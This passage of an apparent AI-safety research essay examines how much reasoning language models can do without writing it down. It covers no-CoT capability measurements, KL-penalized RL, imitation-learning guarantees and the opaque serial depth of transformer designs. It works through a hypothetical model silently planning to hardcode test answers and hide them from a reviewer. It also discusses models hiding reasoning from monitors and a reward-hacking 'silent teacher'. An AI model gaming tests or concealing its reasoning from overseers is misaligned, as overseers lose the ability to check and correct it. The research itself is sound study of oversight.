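How a model fails depends more on its planning mechanism than on how far ahead it plans. A model that plans further ahead than a human speaker should less often begin a sentence it can't finish, but it might more often settle on a conclusion too early and bend its argument to fit. People do that too, so a longer horizon alone need not make the failures strange. A different mechanism can, as when the chess network Leela found a forced checkmate in its middle layers and then played a safer-looking move. Measuring how far ahead Leela looks would not have predicted this. In *An Alien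 Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so nobody can assume that it generalizes from human principles as a person would.

Whether a system can replace a person depends on what the other people involved rely on. A publisher who sees only finished translations is unaffected if the translator plans in an unusual way, but a lawyer cross-examining a witness relies partly on the limits of human planning. Quick follow-up questions work because a witness who is inventing a story needs time to keep it consistent, and may hesitate or slip. A standard transformer takes no longer to compute a step when it is preparing a lie, so the lawyer loses hesitation as a clue even if the model plans exactly as far ahead as a human speaker. A longer planning horizon makes the problem worse because the model can prepare more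 of the story before its first word.

### A task that takes a person 40 minutes

Whether people can check each step depends on how much reasoning it contains. Suppose a person would need 40 minutes to repair a fault in a payroll program, and a model does the repair while writing as little as it can. If each step can hold 10 seconds of human thought, an overseer sees about 240 steps. If each can hold 3.5 minutes, a figure from measurements of unwritten reasoning, the overseer sees about 12. These are minimums, because each step produces one token and models usually write far more tokens than they need.

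Now suppose the model spends two minutes of the job working out how to cheat. It notices that the tests check the pay of only three employees, considers writing those three answers straight into the program, judges whether the reviewer will open that file, and chooses a harmless-sounding comment. If each step covers 10 seconds of reasoning, this takes 12 steps, and each has to leave something in the text for the next one to build on. If a step covers 3.5 minutes, all of this reasoning fits into one step, and the overseer sees only its output.

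If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of spotting trouble at each visible step, it catches the 12-step version 93% of the time and the one-step version 20% of the time. Honest mistakes are also harder to trace in the one-step version. A reader who finds a wrong result may have to reconstruct 3.5 minutes of unwritten reasoning, whereas in the 12-step version they have to search only 10 seconds of it.

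The count of 12 probably overstates the model's ability. If 3.5 minutes is the length at which it succeeds half the time, as task horizons are usually defined, a chain of 12 independent steps of that length would succeed only once in 4,096 attempts, so the model would have to write more often to finish the job reliably. But the detour needs only one such step to succeed, and a 50% chance of that is bad enough for an overseer. Human minutes are also an uneven measure, since a model may do in one step a sum that takes a person a minute and still fail at a judgment that takes a person five seconds.

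Some developers are increasing the computation per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents an open model that runs its middle layers three times for every token and reaches answers in fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens doesn't prove that the model does more reasoning without writing it down, because a better model also makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing.

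Planning a rhyme is a much weaker threat than the detour. Claude 3.5 Haiku only had to choose "rabbit" from a few words with the right sound, and readers could see the choice at the end of the line. But strategic reasoning can lead a model to leave something out, and the rest of the text won't reveal that decision.

The rhyme experiments are still relevant because they show that a model's representation of a word it has not yet written can influence the words leading up to it. The conclusion of a hidden deliberation could have the same effect, but the model has to do the deliberation first, and planning far ahead does not mean it has done that work. If a model plans a whole line ahead but does 10 seconds of work per step, an overseer could check it with a delay of one line. A model that plans as far ahead as a human speaker and does 3.5 minutes of work per step would be much harder to check.

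### Plans that have to appear in the text

The last claim in the table depends on the same quantity. A longer horizon lets a model hold a conclusion for longer before writing it, but doesn't help the model reach one. If reaching a conclusion takes more successive stages than fit in one step, some of the work still has to pass through the text, whether or not the mechanism inside the step is humanlike.

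The claim therefore covers only plans above a certain length, and that length is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in the pretrained model and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link with perplexity and urges all leading developers to publish their figures. In the payroll example, the detour becomes invisible as the work per step rises from 10 seconds to two minutes, even though the planning horizon stays the same.

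Korbak and colleagues expect sabotage to require difficult reasoning, because a saboteur has to plan ahead and avoid detection. The payroll detour involves both but takes only two minutes.

### A guarantee that ignores the inner process

Some safety arguments don't depend on what happens inside a step. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with a demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely when a particular kind of imitator, which copies that person, is in charge instead. The proof doesn't rely on how either of them thinks.

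The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it watches the demonstrator act. It ranks the models by weight and takes a model seriously if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action a, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

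π<sub>imitator</sub>(a) = min<sub>π′</sub> π′(a), over the models π′ that it takes seriously.

Where the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

If the minimum is taken over a set of models that includes the true one, it can't exceed the true probability. Including the times the demonstrator acts, any action then happens at most (1 + θ) times as often as it would with the demonstrator alone. When θ is 20%, an action the demonstrator takes 1% of the time happens at most 1.2% of the time. An action the demonstrator would never take does not happen. The small excess can build up over a long life, so the proof also has to show that requests for help become rarer. It does this by showing that the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite lifetime is finite.

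In a toy simulation, the imitator took over part of the work of a travel agent who passed on restaurant preferences for three fussy clients. In one case, its plausible models gave a recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%, so it used the lowest, 11%. Over 32,768 time steps it queried the agent about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantee has demanding assumptions. The demonstrator's true policy must be on the list, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic because any computer model of a person will differ from the person. The designers must estimate the prior weight of the true policy and set α well below it. The world must respond to an action the same way whoever takes it, and the demonstrator must remain available to help.

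The bounds are also extremely loose. With equal prior weights on the simulation's 531,441 models, the formula limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>, but the sum could never have exceeded 32,768 in a run of that length. The imitator did well, but the theorem gave no useful assurance in advance that it would. Today's language models, in any case, don't take the minimum over competing models of a person, and nothing in their pretraining makes them stop and ask.

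Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. Most of those arguments describe how a subroutine inside the imitator could take it over, which makes the inner process relevant again. Another difficulty is that people have only ever acted with human amounts of power, so an accurate imitation of ordinary people is little evidence of what they would do with power over everyone else.

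### Adding reinforcement learning to an imitator

When developers apply reinforcement learning, a common precaution is to penalize the model for moving away from the pretrained one. Training then aims for the highest value of

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for a text x, π₀ the pretrained model, π the new one, and β the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best possible outcome:

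π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the pretrained model with each text reweighted by its reward. Suppose one in a thousand of the pretrained model's answers uses a trick that earns a reward of 1, while all the others earn nothing. With β at 0.2, the trained model uses the trick 13% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. Only an answer to which the pretrained model gives a probability of exactly zero is sure to stay out.

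An imitator can seldom be certain enough to rule out an action completely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a model that stays close to an imitator may not stay close to the person being imitated. Suppose the person would never do X, but the imitator gives X a probability of 1% because it has not seen enough data to rule X out. A trained model that does X 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

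Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any event that has never happened before, such as the agent's first email to the White House, each model has a variant that behaves identically until that event and then pursues reward. Both predict all past behavior equally well, so past data cannot distinguish them. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, the imitator still gives it at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about Δ bits, even if no human would ever behave that way. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extraordinarily slowly.

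Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. A trained agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral without that training played the student, and the agent earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

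The agent learned to say nothing. A silent student was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward each time. When the agent was allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats, it used much of that limit on the first empty replies. Further silence then added almost no divergence, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to more empty replies after the first few. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations. A behavior within 10 nats of Mixtral can be one that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

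This outcome was bad but not dangerous. The experiment confirms that reward can push an imitator into simple behavior that its human sources would not show, but it does not confirm the theorem's more worrying premise that policies close to the maximum reward are simple. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator from the 2021 paper instead, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. That imitator gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any agent within a given divergence of it is at least as close to the demonstrator.

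### How reward changes written reasoning

Reward can also move the chain of thought away from human text. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* collects odd phrases from models' chains of thought, such as "Glean disclaim disclaim", and cases where models apparently use "watchers" to mean human overseers. Contributors to the discussion around *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about how serious this is in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. One compares o3's style to private shorthand and says it drifted because nothing in training rewarded a humanlike style. Another expects the drift to shrink as long as odd language is less efficient than English, because training costs and good RL methods both discourage waste. This argument gives some reason to expect less gibberish, but it doesn't rule out a private shorthand that is efficient.

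A chain written in perfect English can also have little influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares RL with and without reasoning chains on a range of tasks, and concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the chain influence the answer or to let a reader verify it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that this kind of training can improve monitorability without anyone aiming for it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* calls the earlier evidence inconsistent, but identifies one clear way to damage monitorability. If developers penalize a model for writing problematic reasoning, it may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behavior.

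Findings also conflict on whether models can control what they write in their chain of thought. In March 2026, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought, compared with 61.9% in its final answers, and control decreased with more RL. In November, OpenAI found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase control. The effect of training may depend on what it rewards, so the low figures from March are weak evidence about later models.

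Pachocki writes that OpenAI is progressively less able to rely on these chains. He gives three reasons: models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing out their reasoning. None of these reasons concerns how far ahead a model plans its words. Some of the loss may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward chains for being informative about the model's own output, which improved monitorability in three models whose chains had deliberately been made harder to monitor.

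RL may matter more for safety than the planning horizon because it can remove the support for several claims at once. With a long horizon, a reader learns the model's goal later. If RL changes what the words in the chain of thought mean, or the chain no longer determines the answer, the reader may never learn it. RL also stops the model from matching human text, and that match had limited its ability.

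### Small readable steps or a humanlike process

People who favor small, readable steps can accept that the process inside each step is unlike human reasoning, just as a mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author found it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring chains of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But ordinary sentences don't have to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, as the lines of a proof do. A model can truthfully write "I'll simplify this file" and still omit its reason for doing so. The case for small steps therefore holds only where each step is too small to contain a reason worth hiding and training has not taught the model to write for the monitor.

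The case for a humanlike process is that checkers find only the problems they think to look for, but people have long experience of how other people go wrong. This would be an advantage, but matching the human planning horizon would not provide it. A network trained to prepare its words no further ahead than a speaker does could still choose them in a way that no person would. The silent teacher, for example, would satisfy any limit on the planning horizon.

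## Measuring what a model can do without writing its reasoning down

Small, readable steps help an overseer only if the model can do little unwritten reasoning within each one. To measure how much it can do, researchers give the model hard problems and make it answer immediately. The problems it can still solve show its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability, which researchers often express as the time a person would need to solve the same problems.

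### How a score becomes a number of minutes

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which METR defined task horizons for agents. To adapt it, an evaluator forbids the model to reason in writing, records which problems it solves, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>).

Here t is the time a person needs for a problem, and p(t) is the model's chance of solving it. Fitting the curve means choosing the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as problems get longer.

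Suppose a model solves 86 out of 100 problems that take a person one minute, 69 out of 100 that take two minutes, 45 out of 100 that take four and 23 out of 100 that take eight. The best fit has a β of about 1 and an h of about 3.5 minutes. On this curve, the model's success rate is 80% for problems that take a person about 80 seconds.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics

In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used this method to estimate a no-CoT horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on easy competition mathematics. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes the 907 problems he used, of which about 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle school competition, and most of the rest from Hungarian high school contests.

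In each prompt, Greenblatt gave the model ten solved examples and told it to reply with only a number and no reasoning. Anthropic's models also had to continue a reply that Greenblatt had started with "Answer:". Under these conditions Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems. When it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning first, it solved 91%.

Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American high school competition; Greenblatt did not time any people. Of the problems it rated at three to four minutes, it solved about half without written reasoning. Among these, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs, but miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

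Opus 4.5 solved 51% of the problems when the prompt contained each problem five times, up from 45%. It gained about as much when the problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 or by 300 words of meaningless Latin. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, because Greenblatt compared results on the same problems. The instructions announcing the filler might have made the model try harder, but it still scored 50% without them.

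Adding filler or repeating the problem probably helps because the network computes activations at every position in the prompt, including the added ones, and can combine them when it answers. This lets it do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them, because the added text is fixed in advance and can't carry intermediate results as a written chain of thought can. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 in models that can use the repeats.

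*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but it left open whether larger models would. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, was the first model to gain measurably in Greenblatt's tests, so the ability had existed for well over a year before Greenblatt found it.

### What raises no-CoT capability

OpenAI's study of November 2026 examined how pretraining, architecture, RL, and training on model-generated text affect people's ability to monitor a model through its chain of thought. It measured this indirectly, through no-CoT capability (how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought) and controllability (how far a model can shape its chain of thought when told to). Pretraining that gave the base model lower perplexity improved no-CoT capability, and so did some changes to the architecture.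 RL and model-generated data could increase controllability.

Neither measure directly shows that a monitor will miss something. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write its reasoning out, and OpenAI had found a year earlier that models are easier to monitor when they write longer chains of thought. The company calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. It has little reason to exaggerate this, since monitorability is central to its own safety cases.

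On December 5, draganover collected further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of models fine-tuned from it. draganover also argues that architecture can raise this capability further, and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once per token.

If the link holds, models' capacity for unwritten reasoning has probably grown quickly in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, calculated with natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures.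 Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

Greenblatt's figures for older OpenAI models allow a rough check of whether perplexity drives no-CoT capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came out nearly three years apart. If perplexity does drive no-CoT capability, that capability should have changed little too. Greenblatt tested models on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. Without repeats or filler, GPT-4 solved 10.5%, GPT-5.1 solved 15.7% and GPT-5.2 solved 25%. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 was small for a period in which OpenAI's models improved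 enormously at written reasoning. But no comparable drop in perplexity accompanied the jump to GPT-5.2, so something else must have contributed, perhaps training that included more arithmetic.

Perplexity is hard to compare across models. Mowshowitz notes that the scores depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's test text is also code, some of which models may have written, so a lower score on it does not strictly show better prediction of human writing. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some reassurance about testing on code. He measured 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and their scores on the three correlated strongly.

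Ivanov also predicted each model's score on a combined index of many benchmarks from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models' scores rose overall. The models could reason in writing, so better RL may explain much of the rise. Repeating the analysis with written reasoning forbidden would show whether no-CoT capability also rises at a fixed perplexity, or whether it depends on pretraining more than other abilities do.

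### Better imitation, more unwritten work

The safety argument from imitation assumes that the system's outputs match a human's and that each step is small. These premises conflict because pretraining improves the match by lowering the loss, and models with a lower loss tend to do more in a step. A developer who trains a more faithful imitator should therefore expect it to need less written reasoning.

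This fits the earlier argument that predicting a text can take more work than writing it. But none of this evidence shows that lowering perplexity itself raises no-CoT capability. Developers who lower perplexity usually also use larger networks, better data and new architectures, any of which might raise that capability directly. In an extreme example from Ivanov's footnote, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

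The correlation matters to overseers even without a proven cause, because developers are unlikely to stop improving pretraining. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before release, point to a similar trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

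### How far to trust the minutes

Memorized answers can make the measurement unreliable. Greenblatt first considered three well-known sources of problems, including past AIME papers, but Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of them without written reasoning, and solved hard ones as often as easy ones. It had evidently memorized many of the answers. A logistic curve fitted to such results is almost flat, so the point where it would cross 50% is not informative. On the 907 problems Greenblatt used instead, success fell smoothly as the estimated time rose. This is good evidence against widespread memorization, although Greenblatt thinks most of the problems were probably somewhere in the training data.

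The estimated times are a weaker point. If Opus 4.5 estimated twice the true time for every problem, its real horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the error would cancel out in comparisons between models. It would be worse if Opus 4.5 gave short times to problems that happen to be easy for it, because the curve would then look more orderly than with real human times. Greenblatt does not trust the ratings below half a minute, so he left three of the weakest models out of the analysis. Timing even a few dozen students on a sample of the problems would resolve much of this uncertainty.

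The prompt also affects the result, sometimes by a lot. On the generated arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro solved 53% of the problems when the prompt stated each problem once and 68% when it stated each one ten times. With filler that counted to 100, Gemini solved only 32%, although the same filler helped Opus 4.5. An evaluator who had tried only the filler would have badly underestimated Gemini. Published horizons are therefore best read as lower bounds, since someone may later find a prompt that works better.

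A test can also overstate what a model can do without writing its reasoning down if the answer format leaves room for reasoning. A long number takes several tokens, and each token gives the network another step of computation. In a list, the early items can serve as notes for the later ones. Evaluators can avoid this by asking questions with one-token answers. Greenblatt suggests asking whether a piece of code is correct or contains a backdoor.

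Such questions would also be closer to what overseers worry about. Competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the extra text may help only with that. Greenblatt regards mathematics as unusually serial, meaning that each part of a solution tends to depend on the one before, so a model might fit more minutes of some other kind of thinking into a single step. It might also fit fewer, if the task is judging whether a colleague will open a file. A horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition problems therefore doesn't show that a model can do 3.5 minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning about how to deceive someone.

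The horizon also doesn't show that the model thinks as a person would for that long. In the octopus problem, the first tentacle can be paired with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and the next with any of three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3, or 105. A student may need several minutes to find this method. A network that has seen many pairing problems may recognize the type and do two multiplications. The horizon measures only about how long the problem would take a person.

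### Why minutes cannot replace a horizon in words

When Opus 4.5 answers "105", it has almost no later text to plan, whether the problem takes a person ten seconds or ten minutes. Repeating the problem in the prompt lengthens the no-CoT horizon, which is measured in minutes of human time, without lengthening the answer. So the no-CoT horizon can change while the planning horizon stays the same, and no formula converts one into the other.

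No-CoT ability and planning horizon may still grow together. Planning generally increased with model size in the rhyme and article experiments, and pretraining rewards a network both for anticipating later words and for working out results. Researchers could test this by measuring both quantities in each model of an open family such as Qwen-3. If they rose together, a no-CoT score might serve as a rough warning that the planning horizon had changed too. The score would be much easier to obtain, because measuring a planning horizon requires changing the model's activations. Greenblatt needed only the models' answers, so outsiders can run such tests on a closed model if its developer lets them turn off written reasoning.

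## Limiting unwritten reasoning by the depth of the network

An evaluator can run a no-CoT test only on a finished model, and the result depends on the choice of prompt. The network's design limits unwritten reasoning because it determines how many calculations can build on one another before the next token appears. An evaluator can work out this limit from the design before training starts.

### Why long serial reasoning passes through text

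In a transformer, information moves only up through the layers and across to later words. Suppose a network with 26 layers reaches an intermediate result at layer 20. Layers 21 to 26 can use that result at every later word, so at most six further layers can build on it, however much text follows. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such a result "depth-frozen". The network has to output the result as a token to run it through all 26 layers again.

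A token carries much less information than a hidden state. Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token conveys at most 18 bits. Its hidden state at each layer has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 18,000 bits. If the lower layers need more information from a hidden state than one token can carry, the network has to write more tokens or compute the information again.

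Korbak and colleagues based their case for monitoring partly on this bottleneck, and *Ceiling of a Task* proves a version of it. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach. Replacing a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a repeat of the question, keeps accuracy at or below the ceiling. A computation of fixed depth also cannot produce a good imitation of a chain that raises a model's accuracy above the ceiling. The tokens of such a chain have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the problem.

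The same paper tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Erasing the chain of thought before the model answered lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. This fits the theory, because the serial work is done by the end of the chain, and a single step can then find the answer whatever order the sentences are in.

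The theorems concern problems that grow without limit. They don't establish how long a particular problem must be before a particular network has to write out its reasoning, and nobody knows that length for competition mathematics. They are therefore compatible with Claude Opus 4.5 solving nearly half of its easier competition problems without written reasoning.

### Circuit depth and opaque serial depth

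Counting layers gives a rough measure of serial work, but researchers can disagree about what a layer is. An attention layer does more serial work than a simple multiplication by weights, and some designs add small normalizing operations that may or may not count as layers. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed using circuit depth instead, a measure from the theory of computation.

A circuit breaks a function down into elementary operations, called gates. Here, a gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. It measures how long the calculation would take if any number of gates could work at once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at the same time,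 then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network f is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min<sub>C</sub> max<sub>P</sub> length(P),

where C ranges over circuits that compute f and P over the paths through C. The definition limits the size of C. Otherwise a gigantic table with the answer to every possible input would count as a circuit, and even elaborate reasoning would seem shallow.

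Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of computation that contains no point people can read. In a standard language model, the readable points are the tokens, so this is the depth of a single forward pass at the longest text the model can handle, even if the model reasons in writing for hours.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The hidden units then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

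| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (one product) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four products) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 (four products) | none | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Adding layers to a network increases its depth much more than widening them does. Using eight units in each hidden layer instead of four would raise the number of weights from 24 to 80, but the depth only from 9 to 11. Keeping four units per layer and adding a third hidden layer would raise the depth from 9 to 13.

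Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is generally infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same function as the network gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

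The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 to the largest model's bound.

They also released a calculator that derives a bound from a network's code in seconds, a task that may take a person several hours. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high, partly because it separately counts some additions that a better circuit would merge.

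The calculator can be even less accurate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It gave one such design a depth of 4,096 and Gemma 3 12B a depth of 11,268, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But they had evaluated the first design on 512 tokens and Gemma on its maximum length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order for the newer Gemma 4 family, with 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger ordinary one. The paper explains that the program sorts tokens by expert and later undoes the sorting, which inflates the calculator's figure without adding to the true depth.

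### Designs that let reasoning bypass the text

Opaque serial depth grows differently depending on which routes information can take between readable tokens. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the hidden state, T the length of the text and K the number of reasoning steps the model does not write out. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Route of the longest unread path | Growth of depth |
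|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of thought | Through the whole network at every latent step | K · L(log T + log D) |
| Opaque memory | Through every earlier session that contributed to the memory | No bound from L, D and T |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer, so its unwritten reasoning can get longer with every token. In a latent chain of thought, such as Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A model that stores activations in a permanent memory can read them in a later session, process them further and store the results, so its unwritten reasoning can keep growing as long as people use the system.

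The full-bandwidth transformer is harder to recognize from the outside because it still writes ordinary text. At each step, Wang and colleagues combine the latest token with the final hidden state that produced it:

input = (W<sub>H</sub>h) ⊙ σ(W<sub>G</sub>e).

Here h is the hidden state, e is the list of numbers that represents the token, and W<sub>H</sub> and W<sub>G</sub> are learned weights. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden state's content gets through.

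Wang and colleagues trained versions with one billion parameters. After pretraining on 200 billion tokens and instruction tuning, the model solved 67.9% of a set of school mathematics problems with feedback and 64.5% without it. A standard model pretrained on the same amount of data, but with less computation, solved 62.9%. Before instruction tuning, feedback also often shortened the written reasoning, as expected if the hidden state carried intermediate results. This effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the training examples came from models that reason in text.

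According to Wang and colleagues, feedback does not change how serial depth grows as the model writes. With or without it, a text of T tokens can contain a path of T trips through the network. In a standard transformer, this path runs through the tokens, where a monitor can read it. With feedback, an equally long path also runs through the hidden states, so the opaque serial depth grows with every token.

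In November, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extended the idea so that each block of layers can use the previous token's outputs from that block and all higher blocks.

### NLS depth and what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points researchers mark as readable. To choose these points, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from its text or considering what training optimized the text for. The first approach requires a finished model. In work that first appeared in September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues developed the second approach into a rule that developers can apply in advance. They call the resulting measure NLS depth.

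Under their rule, an output counts as a readable bottleneck if pretraining first taught the model to produce understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Developers may not later add outputs that had no meaning in that material, such as hidden states or invented tokens. They also may not adapt the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data, or send training signals backward through the tokens as if they were an ordinary layer.

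The condition about types of data closes a loophole in which a developer takes a network that reasons in hidden states and attaches a natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool that described the planned "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6. The tool would turn each hidden state into a long passage of English and back before the next step. All the reasoning would pass through English words, but the words would only be a code for the hidden state.

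The rule otherwise lets developers use as much ordinary reinforcement learning as they like, and the chain of thought still counts as readable even if this training garbles it. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how readable a chain will remain.

Their gates are also more powerful. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' operations may fit into one. For Gemma3-1B, they count a depth of 73 for each of the 22 layers that attend only to nearby text, 79 for each of the four that attend to all of it, and 32 for choosing the token:

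22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

This is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the same network, so figures from the two definitions can't be compared directly. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their designs secret report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

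where L is the number of layers, d the width of the hidden state and S the length of the text. The terms with d come mostly from adding up products across the width of the network, and the term with S from adding up information over earlier positions. For Gemma3-1B, the formula gives 1,976, about 1% more than the detailed count.

Suppose a larger network has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole network has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the width adds 240, doubling the text length adds 60, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160. The table shows what happens if developers reuse the same layers.

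| Use of the 60 layers | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Once per token | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Middle 20 layers three times, the rest once | 100 × 86 | 8,600 |
| All layers four times | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
| 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

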